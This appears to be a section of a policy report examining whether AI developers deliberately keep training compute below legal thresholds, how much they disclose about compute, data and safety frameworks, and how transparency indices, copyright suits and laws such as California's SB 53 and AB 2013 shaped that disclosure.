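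Grok-3 came out the month after the federal threshold lapsed, but xAI must have started training it by about November 2024, while the order was still in force. This date follows from Epoch AI's assumption that the largest training runs last about 100 days, which is based partly on what it knows about Grok-3. xAI had begun using its Colossus data centre in August 2024. The release is therefore weak evidence that developers had been holding back larger runs until the threshold lapsed. Trump had promised to revoke the order, so xAI could have anticipated the change, but the order required only reports and carried no penalty of its own.

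OpenAI's releases are even harder to explain as avoidance, because its flagship model apparently shrank while no American threshold was in force and grew after one returned. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model. GPT-5 followed in August, and outside analysts believe it was smaller. Between those releases, bills with thresholds of 10^26 operations were still moving through the legislatures of California and New York. GPT-6 Astra, whose estimated training compute is much larger, came out in September 2026, eight months after California's law took effect.

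OpenAI's own measurements also show no slowdown in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss, for which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after a break in the trend in February 2026. Bigger runs and better algorithms can both lower the loss, so the break does not prove that OpenAI's runs grew. But a slower fall would have been more likely if OpenAI had cut back its pretraining in response to California's law.

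### Anthropic's smaller models

Anthropic is a more plausible case of a developer deliberately staying below the thresholds, since it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that some of these models advanced the frontier and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure includes the later stages of training, which California counts.

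The disclosure also shows how far outside estimates can miss. In a reply to backslashN, the analyst Vladimir Nesov recalled that he had put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations. That guess assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After Anthropic's statement he lowered his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

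6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Both sets of assumptions had seemed consistent with Anthropic's prices for the models, yet the resulting compute estimates differ fourfold and fall on opposite sides of the American threshold. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and so may Opus 5.5.

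Anthropic did not give a total for each model, which a bunching test needs. If several Claude models had each used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, it would be reasonable to suspect avoidance. If they had each used 3 × 10^25, the threshold probably would not explain their size, because a developer that wanted only to stay below it could have used three times as much computation per run. Kaplan said that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, which favours the second possibility, but he did not say how many or how much less.

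Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the company counts computation. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may owe some of its ability to distillation from Mythos, a larger model. If so, the total for Opus depends on whether Anthropic included the computation Mythos used to generate training text. Totals also depend on whether a company counts the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. These choices could put a model near 10^26 on either side of the threshold, but a model counted at a third of that would be over it only if the company had left out a very large amount of computation.

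Anthropic was already building leading models below 10^26 operations when no American threshold was in force. In March 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour and half of an H100's peak speed, $30 million buys about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. This is strong evidence that the company had reasons other than a legal threshold for modest training runs. But Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, and most of its 2026 models stayed below the threshold. Without compute totals, outsiders can't tell whether it trained them with several times the compute of Sonnet 3.7 or changed its plans.

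Anthropic's statements about the threshold are evidence against deliberate avoidance. McCandlish has criticised reliance on 10^26 alone, and Anthropic supports a lower threshold, which would cover more of its own models. A developer exploiting a gap in the law would have little reason to point it out and ask legislators to close it. This evidence is limited because a lower threshold would also cover more of Anthropic's competitors, and legislators were probably part of the intended audience. California had announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards only 16 days earlier, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

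### Other reasons for smaller runs

Algorithmic progress is the most important rival explanation, and Kaplan himself gives it. He wrote that it has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues estimate that it increases efficiency about sixfold a year.

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. Combined with better algorithms, this multiplies effective compute by about 26 a year, and algorithms account for about 55 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 per cent for their share of overall progress. Both figures are rough, but either would mean that a company with unusually good algorithms could lead the field without the largest training runs.

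Better algorithms do not explain why a company would choose a smaller run, though, because Anthropic could have applied the same methods to 10^27 operations and trained a stronger model. The explanation must be that the extra computation has a better use or that a larger model has some disadvantage.

Reinforcement learning was one such use. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but on Anthropic's index of capabilities GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better, with a loss of about 0.876, but scored only 137. OpenAI had refined o3 through reinforcement learning, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to that training.

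oaoage reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

These results gave developers a commercial reason to spend their next dollar on reinforcement learning instead of a larger pretraining run. They did not create much of a legal loophole, because every American state law with a threshold counts reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer could stay below 10^26 operations this way only if reinforcement learning improved the model with less compute than pretraining did, and that would be a reason to switch even without the law.

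Another reason to prefer smaller models is that they take less computation to serve to users. Serving a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so serving a model uses more computation than training it did once users have put about three times as many tokens through it as it was trained on. A company with hundreds of millions of users can pass that point quickly.

However, serving costs limit the number of active parameters more directly than they limit training compute. A developer can train a small model on more text, which raises the one-time cost of training but not the cost of each answer. The returns from extra text diminish, so a limit on parameters will eventually limit the useful size of the training run too. But that limit depends on a company's customers and hardware, and there is no reason for it to fall just below 10^26.

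This explanation fits the move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov argued that OpenAI had too few of Nvidia's newest server racks to offer a very large model to all its users. He expected it to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until enough racks were running, in mid to late 2026. He thought xAI might be able to serve a larger model sooner because it had fewer users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, within the period he had named. One correct prediction is limited evidence, but a prediction based on the legal threshold would have been that OpenAI would keep its models smaller, because California's law took effect in the meantime.

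Companies are not short of computation overall. You calculates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both have been adding computing capacity faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI. At the prices used above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million, so the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 90 such runs. Companies also have the buildings for larger runs. The record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

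Much of what developers spend on computing goes to work that no legal threshold covers. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $2 billion went on serving users and $5 billion on research and development, with most of the research and development money probably going to experiments and models that the company did not release. A developer can triple its spending every year by running more experiments and answering more questions, without making its largest training run any bigger. Growth in total spending is therefore not, by itself, evidence for or against the claim that developers deliberately keep training runs below the thresholds.

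### Whether avoidance is worth the trouble

California can fine a large company at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 1 per cent of the $110 million needed to reach the threshold. Crossing the threshold is legal, and a developer is fined only if it then breaks its duties. By staying below, it mainly avoids the work of assessing and documenting the model's risks, and the attention that published reports may attract.

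A company gains even less from staying below the threshold once it has trained one frontier model. It is then a frontier developer under California's law, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must have a safety framework regardless of the size of its other models. Keeping the next model below 10^26 operations would exempt it only from the reports specific to that model. Anthropic is in this position if Mythos or Fable crossed the threshold.

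A developer that wants to stay below the threshold also has to decide early. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the legal definition of a frontier developer, which includes a company that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 9 × 10^25 to avoid the law might already be a frontier developer. Planning documents would therefore be better evidence of avoidance than the model's final size.

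How much a developer loses by staying below a threshold depends on how large the model would otherwise have been. Cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 operations removes a quarter of the compute. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they make up the difference in about two months. At the same rate, cutting GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 would set OpenAI back by about 15 months, and no company in close competition would accept that delay to avoid some paperwork. Avoidance is plausible only for models that would have been slightly above a threshold, and outsiders have the most trouble telling which side of it those models are on.

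The companies with the largest models have accepted the duties that apply above the thresholds. The seven highest estimates of training computation in Epoch AI's database all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, according to Our World in Data. xAI advertised the amount of computation used to train Grok-3. For these companies a large training run is a selling point, and qualifying for special regulation may help to advertise a model.

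Smaller developers may behave differently. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, expresses little worry about OpenAI or other leading companies but asks what "some other actor" might do. Its main concern is that a developer could split a run across several data centres. SB 1047 would have required data centres to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, but a developer could have avoided this by buying less than that amount from each one.

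Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a secret run of this kind is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of eventually being caught. This argument is convincing for hidden runs at the frontier. It does not apply to a company that openly stops at 9 × 10^25 operations, which has nothing to hide. It is also less convincing at the European threshold, where a run costs about $11 million at the prices used above.

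A small company has a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold in Europe than in the United States. California's heavier duties and its civil penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up gains little by staying below 10^26 operations. The European duties for systemic-risk models have no such revenue test, and the maximum fine is at least €15 million. That exceeds the cost of a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is about $13 million. A company planning such a run would lose little by cutting it by a quarter, and could then avoid the evaluations and incident reports. If avoidance is happening anywhere, it is most likely just below 10^25, among companies whose models are too obscure for Epoch AI's database to cover well.

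## What developers reveal about model size, compute and training data

Developers of most leading models no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. In 2020, by contrast, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that their new language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. They also listed the model's five sources of text and the share of training each supplied, from 60 per cent for a filtered copy of the public web to 3 per cent for Wikipedia.

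OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, includes exam results and safety tests but omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and how the company assembled the data. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason and that safety would matter more later. His ranking is credible because it was slightly awkward for a company that presents safety as its mission. Google disclosed the size of its PaLM model, 540 billion parameters, in 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 in May 2023.

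### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best record of what developers have disclosed since then is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators for its flagship model, worth one point each. "Upstream" indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and compute. "Model" indicators cover its properties, tests and safeguards, and "downstream" indicators cover its distribution and use.

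Two researchers separately score every indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, then settle their differences. They disagreed on about 15 per cent of decisions in each of the first two editions, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). Companies see their scores before publication and can contest them.

Because every indicator counts equally, a company gains as much from publishing its terms of use as from disclosing its training compute. It can therefore score respectably while disclosing almost nothing about how it built the model. In the 2025 edition, 20 indicators concern data and nine concern compute.

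The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. Scores in the latest edition ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Ten of the 13 companies disclosed no energy use, carbon emissions or water use, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Outsiders could use energy figures to make a rough estimate of compute.

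IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, and the only one to let outsiders such as auditors examine it.

### Why the average fell in 2025

Most of the fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, came from a change in which companies the researchers scored rather than from companies disclosing less. Five of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition, with an average of 63, did not appear in 2025, which lowered the overall average by about 3 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered it by another 8 or 9. The remaining 6 points came from the nine companies in both editions, whose average fell from 55 to 49.

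Even those 6 points are not all due to changes in companies' behaviour, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators in 2025 and raised the standard for several of them. For example, a company now earns the single point for basic model properties only if it discloses all of them: the types of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture. The researchers made many such changes at once and did not rescore the 2024 reports by the new rules, so nobody can say exactly how many points companies lost because of the stricter standard.

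Participation also fell. In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that agreed to submit a report on all 100 indicators, and 14 of the 19 they contacted did so. In 2025 only 30 per cent agreed. The researchers compiled the information for six companies themselves, partly using an AI agent that searched for relevant documents. Those six averaged 25, while the seven that submitted their own reports averaged 54, not far below the 2024 figure. Some of the gap must come from information that companies would have supplied if they had taken part, but declining to take part is also a choice about disclosure, and secretive companies are more likely to make it.

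Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Four of the six developers scored higher on the harder 2025 test than they had in 2023, though Google gained only one point. The other two, Meta and OpenAI, had the highest scores in the group in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

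Some of the decline is real, since it also shows up outside the scores. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model in 2025, although it had published long ones for earlier versions. Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in the 2024 index that training its model had taken 6 × 10^23 operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave neither figure, and a change in the indicators doesn't explain the omission, since both editions covered training compute and energy.

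### Whether being ranked leads companies to disclose more

The best evidence that the index changes behaviour comes from the 2024 edition. While preparing their reports and discussing the scores, companies disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not previously made public. They did so in a format the researchers had requested, so it is hard to think of another cause. If every such disclosure earned a point, companies would have averaged about 41 without them, and most of the rise from 37 to 58 would have come from asking companies directly, with only a few points from what they had published on their own.

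Some of this information was easy for the companies to disclose. Several clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, or explained how they enforced their usage policies. But several, including AI21 Labs, which gained 50 points, also revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the European threshold for systemic-risk models. A company may find it easier to be open about a model of that size than about one at the frontier. OpenAI gained one point in 2024, for GPT-4.

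It is less clear that being ranked has a lasting effect. Bommasani and colleagues took inspiration from a study of face recognition. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that accuracy differed greatly between groups of people. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, those three systems had improved considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had gaps about as large as those the first study had found in the other three. Amazon and Kairos worked in the same industry over the same period, so this is good evidence that public criticism caused the improvement.

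The index allows a similar comparison, but the result is different. The eight developers already scored in the 2023 edition averaged 58.3 in 2024, and the six newcomers averaged 57.5, so a previous public ranking apparently made no difference to the score. This comparison is weaker than the one for face recognition because the newcomers had all volunteered and could read the 100 indicators in advance, so the index may have influenced them too. Still, it suggests that companies responded mainly to a detailed request from researchers who would publish the answer, and less to the embarrassment of an earlier low score.

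If so, disclosure should fall when companies stop answering, and this is roughly what happened. Mistral scored 55 in 2024, when it submitted a report, and 18 in 2025, when it did not. The researchers still host the 2024 reports, but each one describes a particular model, so a company that replaces its flagship has to disclose everything again to stay as transparent. Anthropic is a partial counterexample. It also stopped submitting reports but lost only 5 points, because the researchers found most of what they needed in its published documents.

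Companies may have different reasons to care about their rank. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which took the top three places, sell mainly to other businesses. The four companies of this type averaged about five times as many upstream points as the rest. A bank's lawyers may ask where the training data came from before the bank buys a model, but few chatbot users would. Customers probably influence these business-focused companies more than the ranking does.

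The index may also have had an indirect effect through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. A company that ignores its score may later have to provide some of the same information by law.

### Copyright lawsuits and training data

Scrutiny can also make companies less open. The GPT-3 paper listed two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, among the model's training data. In June 2023 the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and their lawyers used that description to argue that so many books could only have come from pirate libraries. A few days later Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, whose paper on its first LLaMA model had named Books3, a collection made up largely of pirated books. Both sets of claimants based their arguments on details that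 the developers had published voluntarily.

These suits cannot be why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's data, because the company did so three months before the authors sued. But programmers had already brought a similar suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over code in November 2022, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI early in 2023. In the interview with The Verge, Sutskever said that OpenAI kept its data secret for much the same reason it kept the number of parameters secret, but he did not respond when the reporter asked whether the data included pirated material.

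It is hard to tell whether a company hides its training data from fear of competitors or fear of lawsuits, because rivals and copyright claimants would both like to see the list of sources. A rival can also learn something from the size of a training run, but a claimant has little use for it. Fear of competitors should therefore lead a company to hide both its compute and its data, while fear of lawsuits should lead it to hide only the data.

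OpenAI and Google fit the first pattern, and Meta's Llama 3 fits the second. In July 2024 Meta reported that it had trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. It explained its methods at length but said only that the data came from a variety of sources. Competition is a poor explanation for why Meta released the weights and disclosed its compute and methods but did not name its data sources.

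Court records show one reason a developer might not disclose its training data. In an internal email from the suit against Meta, a product director discussed training on LibGen, a large pirate library, and proposed several ways to reduce the legal risk. One was that Meta would not disclose that it had used LibGen, TechCrunch reported in February 2025. The email is direct evidence that the prospect of legal trouble led a large developer to keep quiet about its data, and it deserves a good deal of weight because its author was advising colleagues and had no reason to expect the public to read it. But it concerns one company and a dataset of pirated books, and does not establish that companies also hide lawful sources for this reason.

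Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. How a company obtained its data can therefore matter more in court than what the data contained, and an accurate list of sources would show how the company obtained it.

### Laws that require a description of training data

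Lawmakers in California and the European Union have tried to overcome this reluctance by making some disclosure compulsory. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems of any size, so they cannot avoid it by staying below a compute threshold. Each developer must post a summary of its training data on its website, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*).

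The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Developers must list the top 10 per cent of web domains from which they collected text, ranked by volume, or fewer if they are small companies. For commercially licensed data, they need only state that they have licences and for what type of material. They report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens, so models trained on 12 trillion and 40 trillion tokens would fall into the same range. The template also does not ask for the number of parameters, which an outsider would need to estimate the compute.

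European regulators can obtain much more information than the public. Under the AI Act, a developer must keep technical documentation that includes the model's number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Rivals therefore learn nothing, which addresses the objection that disclosure would help competitors, and the regulator gets what it needs to apply the compute threshold. This does not help a researcher who wants to check the regulator's work, or an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book.

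| Information | Public, under the EU template | AI Office, on request | Public, under California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No | Yes | No |
| Training compute | No | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Broad range | Yes | Yes, but a range is enough |
| Sources of data | Main web domains and large public datasets; other sources in general terms | Type and origin of the data | High-level summary |

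OpenAI and Anthropic complied with AB 2013 by posting summaries of their training data. The summaries mostly describe broad categories, such as public web pages, material from commercial partners, and text from users and paid contractors. Both companies had already used similar categories in their system cards before the law took effect, so the law has added little to what the public knows about their data.

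xAI took the law to court instead. The company, which according to Stanford HAI shared no information about its training data in 2025, sued California on 29 December of that year, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets and its methods for cleaning them were trade secrets, so that forced publication would take its property without compensation and also violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that compliance would expose any particular secret.

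xAI's suit is only moderate evidence that developers withhold data for competitive reasons. A company whose real worry was copyright claims would also plead trade secrets, since a court may protect a secret but would have no sympathy for a wish to avoid being sued. But xAI spent money and drew attention to its secrecy to resist a law that others had satisfied with a page or two of generalities, which is more than most companies would do for a motive they did not hold.

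Companies have a strong incentive to keep these summaries vague. AB 2013 sets no penalty, but California could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is small compared with a $1.5 billion settlement. European fines are much larger, so a developer there has more to lose from an inadequate summary.

False statements about training data are also hard to detect. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so failing to extract a book from a model does not prove that the developer left the book out. Questioning a model cannot establish whether somebody consented to the use of their data or what a company paid the people who labelled it. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers, data vendors and consumers who happen to know that a summary is wrong.

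Even an accurate summary may not serve lawmakers' purpose. Shen and colleagues distinguish documentation of a dataset from several levels of access to the data itself. The most limited level would let anyone submit a document and learn whether the dataset contains it. An author who wants to know whether her book is in the data would find that far more useful than a statement that the data includes some copyrighted works, which is true of almost every large model. AB 2013 does not require such access, so she can get a definite answer only by suing, and then her lawyers may see the data if they agree to keep it secret. A stronger disclosure law might reduce the number of such suits, or it might increase it because more authors would learn that they have a case.

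### Why OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves

In late 2026 two developers published the pretraining loss of their models, though no law required it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Anthropic released figures for its own models.

To calculate pretraining loss, researchers take a passage that the model has not seen and record, for each token, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

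loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token)

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the mathematical constant e raised to the power of the loss, and it is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI had already published a chart of loss on text from its own codebase in the GPT-4 report, but it scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equalled 1, and readers could not tell how large any of the models were. The 2026 figures also come from OpenAI's codebase, as Cotra and Denain note. A competitor can learn from these figures how fast OpenAI's pretraining is improving and when it sped up, but not the models' size, compute or training data.

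Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers can agree on such limits only if they publish the figures the limits are based on.

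OpenAI made the disclosure amid outside pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly called on the industry to pace the development of frontier models, and Pachocki linked to his essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the disclosure to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by developers to establish safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, includes his remark and reactions from researchers. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would do the same, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures.

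Anthropic did so four days after Mowshowitz's commentary appeared. The two disclosures came less than two weeks apart, which supports Kaplan's account that he was responding to OpenAI. The public comparisons may have hastened the decision, though Mowshowitz's appeal came too late to have much influence on a technical article containing several years of data. Competition normally makes companies secretive, but here one company's openness put pressure on its rival to match it. This could work only because the two were competing for a reputation for responsibility as well as for customers.

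When Kaplan published Anthropic's data, he also argued against basing a limit on loss, partly because loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, describes the article as a rejection of OpenAI's proposed speed limit. Such a limit would have affected the two companies differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token even if the model predicts no better. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each has a total loss of 90. If the first model's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second's into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. If the same limit applied to both companies without adjusting for this difference, Anthropic's models would appear closer to it than OpenAI's.

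Each company also measured loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact in the shape of OpenAI's curve, and that OpenAI admitted using only a small amount of test data, though Mowshowitz thinks an artefact unlikely. A regulator could ask both companies to test their models on the same text and report the loss per character, which would remove the difference in tokens. Neither company had to do this, because disclosure was voluntary.

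In this debate, Anthropic also released internal measurements of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates its compute. Compute allocation is also one of the Transparency Index's upstream indicators. Anthropic said that it planned to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR had recently used internal data to assess Anthropic's pace of research, and Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report contained the equivalent of OpenAI's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic had shared them with an evaluator in confidence before a competitor's example led it to publish them.

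## Safety frameworks and system cards before and after they became mandatory

Developers have disclosed more about how they manage dangerous capabilities than about how they build their models, and most began doing so voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had each published a safety framework before California required one in January 2026, so the law cannot be the reason these frameworks exist. It may still have changed what they contain and whether companies follow them.

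### From voluntary promises to legal duties

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report on the capabilities, limits and risks of each major new model more powerful than the best at the time. Nine more companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public record. OpenAI got 83 per cent, but the average was about half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly, so these figures measure disclosure better than security.

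The White House commitments did not mention safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its example had encouraged the other two companies. That is plausible, but the British government had also asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

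At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework before a third summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published a framework. All 12 were among the 20 Seoul signatories, so the other eight still had no published framework ten months after the Paris summit.

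The promise did have some effect. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their first frameworks in early February 2025, just before or during the summit, and that timing is hard to explain otherwise. xAI published only a draft. It said it would finish the document within three months but did not release the final version until 20 August.

It is harder to tell whether companies kept the promises in their frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2025), a company-by-company review from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but based this rating on the company's own survey answers. Its findings on Google and Meta were inconclusive.

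The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers of systemic-risk models are expected to write a safety framework, give it to the AI Office, and send the office a report on each model before putting it on the market. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

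Signatories of the Code need only publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code may therefore have led companies to write documents that outsiders never see. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code but is not on METR's list of companies with published frameworks.

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework. The legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch". The publication duty fits that description because the law does not say what standards or methods a framework must contain, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out. Once a company has chosen its standards and methods, however, it must follow them. It must also review its framework at least once a year and, if it changes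 the framework, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The table shows the five American developers with the most capable models. The 2025 versions are those listed in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025).

| Company | First framework | Version in force in November 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Changes around and after the start of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
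| Anthropic | September 2023 | 14 May 2025 | Signed | Separate legal framework just before January 2026; voluntary policy rewritten in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 15 April 2025 | Signed | Separate legal framework in May 2026 |
| Google | May 2024 | 22 September 2025 | Signed | Fuller framework by July 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | Refused | Fuller framework by July 2026 |
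| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 20 August 2025 | Signed safety chapter only | Fuller framework by July 2026 |

### Late and missing system cards in 2025

In 2025 three of these companies released important models without the safety documents that readers had come to expect.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. The company had called the release experimental and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public could already use the model. The first card was only six pages long, and Google published a fuller one on 28 April. On 29 August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish safety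 reports on a fixed timetable. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

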